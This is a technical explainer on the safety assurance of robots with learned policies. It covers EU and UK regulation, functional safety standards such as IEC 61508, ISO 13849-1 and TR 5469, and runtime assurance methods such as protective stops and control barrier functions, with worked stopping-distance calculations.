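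The amendment also clarified what the AI Act means by a safety component. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Under a new paragraph of Article 6, AI used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience, automation or performance optimisation is not a safety component. The next paragraph limits this exemption: AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. A route planner can therefore be exempt only if its failure would not endanger health and safety.

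Under the Machinery Regulation, which keeps its own definitions, a safety function must serve a protective measure. A bad decision by a learned policy that steers a robot down a corridor might injure someone, so the policy could be a safety component under the AI Act without performing a safety function under the Machinery Regulation.

### How the safety function determines the route

Suppose a parcel robot has a learned route policy and a conventional protective stop that uses a certified laser scanner. The policy is used for delivery, and no trained component ensures a safety function, so the robot stays out of Part A and the manufacturer can assess it. The policy might still meet the AI Act's definition of a safety component, but a component is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment for health and safety reasons. This robot doesn't, so the new requirements due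 by 2028 shouldn't apply to its policy.

If the developers replace the scanner with a neural network that recognises people in camera images and triggers the stop, the network ensures a safety function. If it continues to learn in service, or if the broad reading of "self-evolving" is right, it needs third-party assessment by a notified body and is likely to count as high-risk AI. The developers may save the cost of a scanner, but they would then have to meet additional requirements that are not yet fully written.

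The status of the learned route policy in this second robot is less clear. The Machinery Regulation limits the compulsory assessment to the detector, but the AI Act's test is whether the product, here the whole robot, needs third-party assessment. On a literal reading, adding a learned detector could therefore make the route policy high-risk too, if a failure of the policy would endanger people. The Commission may exclude such cases when it writes the new requirements.

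A developer cannot avoid these requirements by calling the policy a navigation feature. If the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on the learned policy to slow the robot near blind corners, the policy is carrying out a protective measure and so performs a safety function. The manufacturer can't easily claim credit for the policy's careful driving while keeping the policy out of the safety functions. A separate speed limiter would resolve the problem if it worked independently of the policy.

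Choosing the conventional design determines who approves the robot, but the manufacturer must still show that the policy's errors do not lead to hazardous situations. The regulation gives little instruction on how to show this, so the manufacturer must choose a method.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States does not generally require a government agency to approve a robot before sale, although some products, such as medical devices, have their own approval systems. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, recognises UL 3300, a standard for service and consumer robots, so approved laboratories can use it to test workplace products. American developers have more freedom than European ones in how they justify a learned policy, but less guidance on how much evidence is enough.

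In the United Kingdom, expectations vary by both sector and product. Northern Ireland differs from the rest of the UK because the EU's Machinery Regulation applies there. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the only article of the 2026 amendment that applies there is the one that changes the Regulation.

Six UK regulatory and assurance bodies discussed autonomous inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester in September 2024. Their remits covered workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, aviation and the environment. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report the discussions without attributing answers to particular bodies. The paper therefore indicates what a developer might be asked, but not what the nuclear or aviation regulator would accept.

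The participants wanted developers to start the safety case early enough in the design to influence the choice of robot. They wanted it to compare several design options under the principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard British test under which a developer keeps adding precautions until the cost of adding more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They also wanted it to state the developers' assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation. They expected simulation and physical tests, first in restricted environments and then more widely, and evidence that operators can intervene when needed.

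One expectation that directly affects learned decision-making is that safety validation tests must demonstrate that the AI and the safety systems are independent. Like EU law, this favours designs whose protection doesn't rely on the learned policy. A nuclear inspection robot used as a case study at the workshop has this structure. A conventional control system drives it around a room containing radioactive material, while a separate software agent monitors safety properties and takes corrective action if the robot violates one. Engineers verify the agent using formal methods. The mission also depends on assumptions that verifying the agent would not guarantee, including a detailed map of the inspection points and stable radiation levels.

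Railways are harder to control. The group discussing a robot that inspects the ground beside the tracks wanted explicit evidence that it would not stray into operational areas. They also worried about trespassers, whom human-operated systems can often handle better. A separate monitor could keep the robot within a boundary but might not help it decide what to do when a trespasser picks it up or stands in its way.

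Abeywickrama and colleagues report that developers should follow designated standards where possible, but that the lack of established standards for autonomous robots complicates approval. Their participants asked for evidence in proportion to the complexity of the robot's function but gave no scale for measuring either. A developer in a regulated UK sector should therefore show the regulator an outline of the safety case before paying for tests, since the regulator may want different ones.

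## Standards-based processes and how far they fit learned software

A standards-based process specifies how much assurance work a given risk requires, which neither the Machinery Regulation nor the British regulators do. Developers grade the risk, look up the measures for that grade, carry them out, and have someone independent check the result. Engineers call this discipline functional safety when protection depends on a control system working correctly. It suits a protective stop built from a laser scanner and ordinary software but fits a trained model much less well, and the standards bodies have not finished adapting it.

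### One protective stop, step by step

The general functional safety standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Machine builders more often use ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the order of precedence for safety measures in ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery risk. Designers first try to remove the hazard through inherently safe design, such as a motor too weak to drive the robot at a harmful speed. They then turn to technical protection, such as a protective stop, and finally to warnings and instructions. Functional safety standards apply to technical protection that relies on electronics or software.

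Suppose the parcel robot has to travel at 1 metre per second to be useful, and is heavy enough to knock someone over. The designers add a laser scanner that detects people ahead and a safety controller that cuts the motor power and applies the brakes. Under ISO 13849-1, the reliability this stop needs depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are often exposed, and whether they can usually avoid the harm. A broken hip could be irreversible, and people in a university corridor are often exposed, but they can probably avoid a robot moving at walking pace in clear view. The stop therefore needs performance level (PL) d, on a scale from a to e. If people usually couldn't get out of the way, it would need PL e.

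IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4 instead. Each level on both scales corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the protection unable to work when someone needs it.

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | At the upper limit, one failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a | 10,000 hours |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 100,000 hours |
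| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | 330,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 1 million hours |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 10 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | None | 100 million hours |

The designers add up the failure rates of the parts that must all work. If the scanner contributes 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the controller 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the braking circuit 10⁻⁷, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d. A fleet of 500 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year, would have a dangerous failure about once every two and a half years. Such a failure would not necessarily injure anyone, because the stop's diagnostics may find the fault before anyone steps in front of the robot.

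To reach performance level d (PL d), designers need a low failure rate and a suitable structure, typically one in which no single fault disables the stop. They also need to control design mistakes. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards treat every software fault as systematic, meaning that someone built it in. No failure rate applies to such faults, so developers follow a prescribed sequence of specification, design, coding and testing, with stricter measures at higher performance levels.

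The next step is validation, in which the team puts a test object in the robot's path, disconnects one channel to check that the other still stops the robot, and repeats the test on a wet floor. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, an explanation by the German statutory accident insurers, notes that the 2023 edition moved validation into the main part of the standard to emphasise its importance. Finally, an independent person or organisation assesses the work. Under IEC 61508, a person outside the team can do this at SIL 1, but a separate organisation should do it at SIL 4.

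### Which standards govern robots

Robot standards set requirements for particular kinds of machine and rely on the general standards for the control system.

| Standard | What it covers | Learned software |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | Electronic safety functions in any industry | Advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above; has no process for training a model |
| ISO 13849-1 (2023) | Safety-related parts of machine control systems | Has detailed software requirements, but for programmed software |
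| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | Sets required levels for safety functions and relies on the general standards for how to reach them |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots; its revision extends to service robots in general | Treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, whatever software makes them |

ISO 13482 comes closest to addressing learned decision-making. It allows a manufacturer to reduce the risk of a wrong decision by making the decision more reliable or by limiting its effects. Both options apply to trained policies as well as written rules, but the standard doesn't explain how to show that a trained policy is reliable enough. It is usually easier to show that the effects of a wrong decision are limited.

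The parcel robot fits the revised ISO 13482 better than the industrial standards, although it would need to be reassessed if it moved to a factory. In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. According to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), the last part of the series covers the responsibilities of companies that use these robots.

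ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. A developer who trains a person detector can therefore follow ISO 13849-1 for the surrounding electronics but still have no listed procedure for the detector itself, which is the part most likely to miss someone.

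### Measures that lose their meaning

The problem is clearest in code coverage. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 "highly recommends" tests that execute every statement. At SIL 3 and above it adds tests that take every branch, and at SIL 4 it adds tests showing that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself. A developer who skips a highly recommended measure has to justify the omission. Coverage figures are useful for hand-written software because if no test has run the lines that handle a blocked scanner, for example, nobody knows whether those lines work.

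A neural network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers. Processing one photograph of an empty corridor can execute almost every statement, and a few more photographs can cover the remaining branches. A team could therefore report 100% statement and branch coverage for a person detector without testing it on an image of a person. Whether the detector finds a person depends on its millions of trained parameters, which the coverage tool doesn't count. Researchers have proposed counting how many artificial neurons the tests activate, but a neuron has no specified function, so activating it doesn't show that it works correctly.

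Tracing has a similar weakness. For the conventional stop, an engineer can link the requirement "stop if the protective field is occupied" to a section of the design, some lines of code and a test. The links show that the team has implemented every requirement and that the code does nothing unexplained. The requirement "detect a seated person" has no corresponding lines in a trained detector. Developers can link it to training images of seated people and to tests on other such images. This is worth doing because it exposes missing data, but the links cannot show that the network has learned nothing else.

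The effects of a change are also harder to contain in learned software. When an engineer edits one module of ordinary software, the team can work out which other modules the edit affects and retest those. Retraining a model that detects people on pictures of wheelchair users adjusts parameters that it also uses to detect everyone else, so the developers have to repeat all the tests. The problem is worse for a model that keeps learning in service. ISO/IEC warns that its behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested.

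Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade article about cars, makes related points about auditing source code and calculating diagnostic coverage. It traces the trouble to the assumption that software is deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, but this explains only part of the problem. A frozen network can be deterministic and still fail to detect a person in a dark coat every time. The harder problem is predicting its output for an input nobody has tried.

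Many measures in existing standards still apply to learned software. Version control works if it includes the training data and settings as well as the code. Reviewers can check the program that runs the network, and engineers can deliberately corrupt its memory to test whether the hardware diagnostics detect the errors. Rules on staff competence also apply. These measures catch ordinary engineering mistakes but rarely reveal the performance limits of a trained model.

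### The ExamAI argument against new tables

In their account of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, Adler and Klaes argue against adapting the standards by adding tables for AI. Such tables would specify measures for data collection, training and testing at SIL 1, SIL 2 and so on. Adler and Klaes discussed their argument at a workshop with industry, accident insurers and standardisation experts.

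A reasonable starting condition is that AI measures should be as effective as conventional ones at the same safety integrity level (SIL). But the standards do not explicitly state how effective the conventional software measures are. Their numerical targets cover random hardware faults, not systematic ones, so a committee has no figure for the new tables of AI measures to match.

Adler and Klaes then consider applying the numerical targets directly to the model and conclude that practical AI would miss them. They compare a SIL 4 target of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per demand with misclassification rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ for common tasks, even after developers apply many of the usual measures.

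SIL 4 is too strict a benchmark for most robots. The protective stop above needs PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2. The better classifiers, which seem to meet the SIL 2 per-demand band of 10⁻³ to 10⁻², can still fall far short of PL d, because IEC 61508 reserves the per-demand bands for functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant. Suppose the parcel robot needs its stop ten times an hour and the detector misses one person in a thousand. The stop then fails dangerously 0.01 times an hour, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

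The size of the gap is still uncertain, because a robot that misclassifies one image of a person may still detect them in another. A camera might take ten images during one approach. If each had an independent 10⁻³ chance of missing the person, the chance of missing them in all ten would be 10⁻³⁰. That figure is not credible, because the same dark coat could cause a miss in every image. The real figure lies somewhere between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³, and developers would have to measure it per encounter, since it can't be derived from published image accuracy.

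The point about missing effectiveness claims is the more durable one, but it also applies to conventional software, since nobody has shown that branch coverage produces SIL 3 software. Conventional measures do have decades of use, which ISO/IEC describes as a robust body of knowledge. A committee could write a table for AI today, but it would have to guess the boundaries between grades.

ExamAI also identified a problem that more rigorous development of the specified behaviour wouldn't solve, because the specification itself may rest on incomplete assumptions. Traditional protective functions are simple, like a light barrier that triggers a shutdown. A robot that steers around people must predict where they will go, so its safety depends on assumptions about their speed, the sensors' view and the kinds of moving object present. If the engineers didn't consider cyclists in a work yard, the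 robot might perform its evasive manoeuvre exactly as specified and still hit one.

Adler and Klaes therefore want developers to argue each case individually. Developers would first show that conventional software could hardly replace the model, then show that they have reduced the consequences of its failures as far as reasonably practicable, and only then argue that the remaining failure probability is low enough. The first two steps are good practice under any method, and they would eliminate many learned safety functions before anyone had to test them. The workshop participants also raised drawbacks: two auditors may judge the same argument differently, few people know both safety engineering and data science, and a checklist can be faster and cheaper.

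### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 contains no requirements, but it gives an example scheme that sorts AI by its role, described by usage levels, and by how well existing methods fit it. The parcel-robot examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network recognises people and triggers the stop |
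| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network tells maintenance staff that the scanner may be dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool generates control logic for the stop |
| B2 | Used only in development; no automated decisions are possible | A tool suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A learned route policy changes how often the robot needs the stop |
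| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of sufficient separation | A speech model announces deliveries from an isolated computer |

Level C is useful for learned decision-making because it covers AI that affects a safety function indirectly. For example, a route policy that takes crowded corridors can make the robot rely on its protective stop a hundred times a day instead of ten. The stop's failure rate per hour doesn't change, but the robot is more likely to need the stop while it has an undetected fault. Level C also includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical. Developers can let the policy slow the robot at corners, claim no safety credit for it, and show that the risk is acceptable without it.

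The technology class depends on the available assurance methods. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. A formula with two inputs and a well-understood physical basis, such as one that estimates braking distance, might qualify. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough but other methods can supply the missing evidence. Class III covers AI for which nobody can identify a sufficient set of methods.

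To determine the requirements for a Class II component, TR 5469 divides it into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and human knowledge, and producing outputs. Developers choose the properties that matter at each stage and set acceptance criteria for them. For a person detector, they might require the data to include people in wheelchairs, the trained model to tolerate small changes in lighting, and the finished system to respond within a fixed time.

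The classes give developers and assessors shared terms, but they don't resolve the hardest cases. A policy that steers from camera images is in Class II if suitable methods exist and in Class III if they don't, so its developers still need to find out whether such methods exist.

### The revisions now under way

The third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes to define its scope. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the UK standards body's page for a draft of Part 1, applies the standard to Class I software and, if developers meet the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. It does not list Class III software, but a note allows SILs for the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A computer could therefore have a SIL 2 rating while the network running on it had none, so a buyer who sees "SIL 2"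 on a data sheet would need to ask which of them it describes.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) records that voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the full edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new route for Class II depends on TS 22440, which is still in draft. AI and functional safety specialists are writing it together, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A webinar announcement by the Danish organisation DIRA lists AI-based decision-making in robotics among the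 upcoming standard's uses. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as a companion to existing functional safety standards, so developers will still need the rest of the functional safety process.

Assessors may start using the documents before they are final. In slides for a safety event, ISA (2024) expected certification bodies to "require" technical reports and specifications even though these are not full standards. Before collecting training data, developers of a learned safety function should therefore ask their assessor which draft or report to follow. If they wait for the final text, they may have to collect the data again.

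### What robots can borrow from cars

Car makers had earlier faced the problem of software that is correct but performs inadequately, and they wrote two documents about it. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a camera cannot see through glare. Adler and Klaes explain that it addresses performance limits and insufficient awareness of the situation, which the main automotive functional safety standard, ISO 26262, does not cover adequately.

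Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios through analysis and design changes, and use exploratory testing to look for unknown ones. A robot developer can use the same approach with little adaptation. For the parcel robot, triggering conditions could include a glass door, a wet floor and a bag that creates a blind corner. The method gives the team a reason to test these conditions even if every component is working.

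ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Embedded Computing Design describes three additions to conventional practice. Developers define the conditions in which the AI should work and show that the vehicle enforces those limits. They document the source and quality of the training data. They provide evidence that the trained system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

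In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, presented at a European Space Agency conference, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) say that most of the standard's technical content is useful outside cars. For robots, this seems right about working methods, since a parcel robot's developers can document their data and define the robot's operating domain just as a car maker does.

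The evidence transfers much less easily from cars to other robots. Cars share roads, traffic rules and a limited set of manoeuvres, so companies can build common collections of scenarios. Other robots range from parcel carriers to arms that fold laundry, and motorway scenarios don't help test either. Small robot companies also have less operating data to show that their tests are representative. But a slow parcel robot can often stop safely where a car on a motorway can't, so its developers may need to prove less about the learned part.

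A robot developer can use ISO/PAS 8800 as a sensible work plan but cannot formally claim conformity with it, because its scope is road vehicles. ISO is now turning it into a series of full standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* shows that the first part entered the work programme on 7 October 2026, so the finished series is probably years away.

### Recognition, delay and misplaced confidence

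The best reason to follow a standard is that other people already accept it. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) explains that companies can reuse components developed under IEC 61508 in different industries, often with an assessment by an organisation such as one of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. The parcel robot's developers can buy a laser scanner rated for PL d, use the supplier's failure data without taking the scanner apart, and compare it with a competitor's on the same scale. An individually written safety argument rarely allows this. The legal benefit of following a standard varies. IEC 61508, for example, is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity.

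Standards also protect against sloppy work. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, notes that some people would prefer light rules for risk reduction below SIL 1. But developers sometimes put data into a system and are satisfied when it behaves well, so Kindermann thinks it reasonable to ask them about managing requirements, controlling versions and proving that the concept is valid, none of which needs a special theory of machine learning.

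Standards are revised slowly, which is a serious weakness. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, two years before deep neural networks transformed image recognition. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (Ladkin, 2022) announced a draft of its successor in October 2022, and the vote on Part 1 closed more than four years later. Some of this delay comes from seeking broad agreement, and haste could produce the untested grades that ExamAI warned about. But a developer choosing a method now must do so before the rules for learned safety functions are ready. Kindermann expects that anyone defending the use of AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, though they might one day have to explain why they didn't use it.

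People can also mistake compliance for safety. The Airbus software at Warsaw met its specification, and a better coding process wouldn't have changed the result. Britain's workplace safety regulator is listed as a contributor to the 61508 Association's (2023) guide to assessing software against IEC 61508. But according to a footnote, this participation does not commit inspectors to accepting such an assessment as "appropriate and sufficient evidence that software is safe".

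The danger is greater for a robot with a learned policy, because a certificate may cover only the conventional part. An assessor could correctly rate the parcel robot's protective stop at PL d without examining where the policy makes the robot wait. The robot could then block a fire exit even though its protective stop works correctly.

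## Protecting people with a conventional safety function

A developer who can't show that a learned policy is reliable can often still limit the harm it does. The policy chooses the robot's actions, while a simpler, trusted mechanism monitors the robot and overrides the policy before anyone gets hurt. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It simplifies the work because developers can assume that the policy may output any command, including the worst possible one, and show that the mechanism still protects people. They then don't need proofs about the policy's own behaviour, which are the subject of *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026).

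The parcel robot's protective stop is the simplest example. Other mechanisms interfere less with the robot's work, but they have more parts to assure.

### Four ways to override a policy

A protective stop triggers when its certified laser scanner detects anything inside a set area, the protective field. Engineers often add a warning field outside it, where the robot slows down. In the robot-arm cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the permitted speed falls in a straight line from normal at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the protective field. If those edges were 4 metres and 2 metres away, the robot would move at half its normal speed when a person was 3 metres away. The paper notes that safety assessors can easily understand a straight line during acceptance tests.

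A Simplex architecture has two complete controllers. The learned policy normally drives the robot, and a simple backup that engineers can verify takes over when the robot is about to leave the region where the backup can still keep it safe. Suppose the backup brakes in a straight line and the switch between them checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. If the robot moves at 1.2 metres per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6, the gap shrinks by 0.28 metres between checks. The switch must act early enough to allow for that distance as well as the distance needed for braking.

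A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out. Engineers model the robot and its surroundings and work out which actions are safe in each state, and the shield replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. An action counts as safe only if it leaves at least one safe action for the next step. Otherwise, the robot could pass every check and still end up with no safe action available. Shielding suits a policy that chooses from a short list of manoeuvres. For example, the shield could replace "continue" with "stop" whenever someone is ahead. But its protection depends on the model, so if the model leaves out glass doors, the shield won't stop the robot from driving into one.

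Policies that output continuous speeds or joint movements need a different kind of filter. With a control barrier function, the filter can adjust a command by the smallest amount that keeps the robot safe, rather than only accepting the command or stopping the robot.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function, *h*, assigns a number to each state of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter permits only commands that satisfy this condition:

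d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The positive constant *α* sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. The smaller *h* is, the more slowly it may decrease, and at zero it may not decrease at all. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one if it carries out the commands and the model is right.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, give the general form, which shows how the command enters the condition:

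∇*h* · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + ∂*h*/∂*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

*x* is the state, such as the angles of the robot's joints, and *u* is the command. The function *f* describes how the state would change without a command, and *g* describes the command's effect. The gradient ∇*h* describes how *h* varies with the state, while ∂*h*/∂*t* covers changes that the robot doesn't cause, such as a person walking closer. In this form, *α* is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does. The filter minimises ‖*u* − *u*_policy‖² to find the command closest to the policy's among those that satisfy the condition.

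Suppose a parcel robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a stationary person, so *h* is the distance minus 0.5. If *α* is 1 per second, the condition limits the robot's speed in metres per second to the value of *h* in metres. At a distance of 2.5 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, so the filter leaves the policy's commanded speed of 1.2 metres per second unchanged. The filter reduces the speed to 1 metre per second at 1.5 metres, and to 0.2 at 0.7 metres. To stay within the limit as it falls below 1.2 metres per second, the robot must decelerate at up to 1.2 metres per second squared. If *α* were 2 per second, it would have to decelerate at up to 2.4, which might be more than its brakes can provide.

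If the person instead walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and is 1.5 metres away, the robot would have to reverse at 0.6 metres per second to satisfy the condition. If it can't reverse, or someone is behind it, it has no permitted command. Developers have to find such cases in advance and provide a backup action for them.

Wilkinson and colleagues applied a barrier filter to π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. Such models output movements in batches, so an obstacle can appear while the arm is still carrying one out. The filter runs faster than the model and checks movements between the model's outputs. It builds *h* from depth-sensor data, so that *h* is zero at obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. The filter covers points across the whole arm and adds a volume around anything the gripper is holding, because otherwise the arm could swing a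 held object into someone.

On SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2% without any retraining, and the arm completed more tasks. The arm still collided in about one trial in eleven. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the sensors never underestimate the size of an obstacle and the arm follows its commanded speeds closely enough. The filter also ran in real time on a real arm among moving obstacles and people. These results don't show whether the filter meets the limit on dangerous failures per hour that applies to a certified protective stop.

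### How much distance a stop needs

A protective stop needs enough space for the robot to stop before it reaches the person, who may be walking towards it in the meantime. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses a version of the standard calculation based on the robot's braking deceleration. If *v* is the robot's speed, *w* the person's, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration, the distance before safety margins is:

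*S* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*)

Suppose the parcel robot travels at 1.2 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 0.8 seconds, so the person can walk for 1.1 seconds before the robot stops.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves while reacting | 1.2 × 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Robot moves while braking | 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.5) | 0.48 |
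| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 1.1 | 1.76 |
| Total | | 2.60 |

The person's walking accounts for about two thirds of the total distance. Slower braking increases both the robot's stopping distance and the distance the person walks before the robot stops. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the total rises to 4.36 metres.

The current general standard for positioning protective devices is ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024). According to DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), its basic formula multiplies the person's approach speed by the system's total response time, then adds a reaching distance and other supplements. The formula uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, which gives the same 1.76 metres. The calculation must also include the 0.84 metres of robot travel, because the 2024 edition requires designers to count the hazard's own movement after the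 person triggers the device, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz.

The 2.6 metres includes no margins. The reaching distance allows for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the field before the scanner detects it. The supplements cover the smallest object the scanner can reliably detect, errors in measuring the positions of the person and the machine, and errors caused by nearby reflective objects. Moving machines also have supplements for low ground clearance and for brakes that weaken with use.

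These margins can be larger than the basic distance. In one of DGUV's examples, a fixed robot stops within 0.3 seconds, during which a person walks 0.48 metres. The example adds 0.85 metres for reach because the scanning system can't reliably detect an arm, and two smaller supplements bring the total to 1.45 metres. The same additions would give the parcel robot 3.57 metres. Its actual margins would differ, since its scanner scans along the floor and the main danger is a collision with someone's body or legs.

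A standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over ISO 13855. For industrial robots, that standard is ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition incorporates parts of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification on working close to people. But Part 2 of ISO 10218 excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so it wouldn't cover a parcel robot among students and visitors.

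ISO 13855 also covers only people aged 14 and over, and doesn't consider running, jumping or falling. These exclusions are reasonable in a factory but matter in a university or a home. A student jogging at 3 metres per second would cover 3.3 metres in the 1.1 seconds that the parcel robot needs to stop. Its developers should base the approach speed on observations of people in the building, and treat 1.6 metres per second as a minimum.

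Published examples also need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of only 0.236 metres, before adding some of the margins, for a robot arm moving at 5 metres per second. The calculation assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 0.05 metres. An arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 0.1 seconds would travel 0.25 metres. The speed, stopping time and stopping distance may each be valid alone, but they are inconsistent with each other.

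### When the robot needs too much space

A 2.6-metre protective field would make the parcel robot nearly useless in a busy corridor, because it would stop whenever anyone came near. The designers can instead fix the distance and calculate the permitted speed. With the same reaction time and brakes, and again no margins, the robot could travel at 0.91 metres per second with a person 2 metres away, but at only 0.35 metres per second with a person 1 metre away. Below 0.48 metres, it would already have to be stationary, because the person could cover that distance before the robot reacted.

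Lowering the top speed to 0.5 metres per second reduces the basic distance to 1.25 metres, less than half the original figure. For a robot that delivers parcels within one building, slower journeys may be acceptable.

Better information about people can also reduce unnecessary stops. Standard separation filters rely on cautious assumptions about human speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements of the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap during a worst-case stop. The version of its filter that adjusts speed and limits how far the robot strays from its path had a 63% lower mean path error than the other version. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let a robot continue working with someone about 0.2 metres away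 by calculating everywhere the robot and the person could reach. These methods need continuous measurements of the person's position, so the safety function must include a more capable sensor that is harder to certify.

Designers can also allow contact but limit its force. The permitted speed then depends on the robot's mass and shape and on tables of how much force and pressure a person can tolerate. This works well for a light, padded robot that travels slowly, but less well for one that carries a heavy load or something sharp.

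### What the developers still have to show

Runtime assurance bases the safety argument on the mechanism that overrides the policy, rather than on the policy itself. That mechanism has four parts, and a failure in any of them can leave people unprotected.

| Part | What the developers must show | Possible failure on the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | They detect people in time, everywhere in the operating domain | The scanner's beam passes above someone lying on the floor |
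| Monitor | It recognises danger early enough, and its assumptions about people and brakes are true | It assumes a dry floor |
| Switch | It overrides the policy in time, and the policy can't bypass or reset it | An overloaded computer delays the stop signal |
| Backup action | It makes the robot safe from every state in which the switch might act | The robot stops across a fire exit |

The safety argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory further divide the monitor into three guards. An environmental guard checks whether conditions are suitable, a health guard looks for signs that the learned model is under stress, and a behaviour guard checks whether the system's inputs or outputs leave their normal range. A light sensor that detects when it is too dark for a drone to fly is fairly easy to assure, but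 a guard that relies on the learned model's own confidence is much harder. One such method produces a confidence score that is not a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing and recalibrate it whenever they change the model.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want an analysis of whether the same cause could disable both the learned component and its guard. Giving the guard a different kind of sensor provides some defence. If the parcel robot's policy uses a camera and its protective stop uses a laser scanner, darkness is unlikely to defeat both, but a glass door might.

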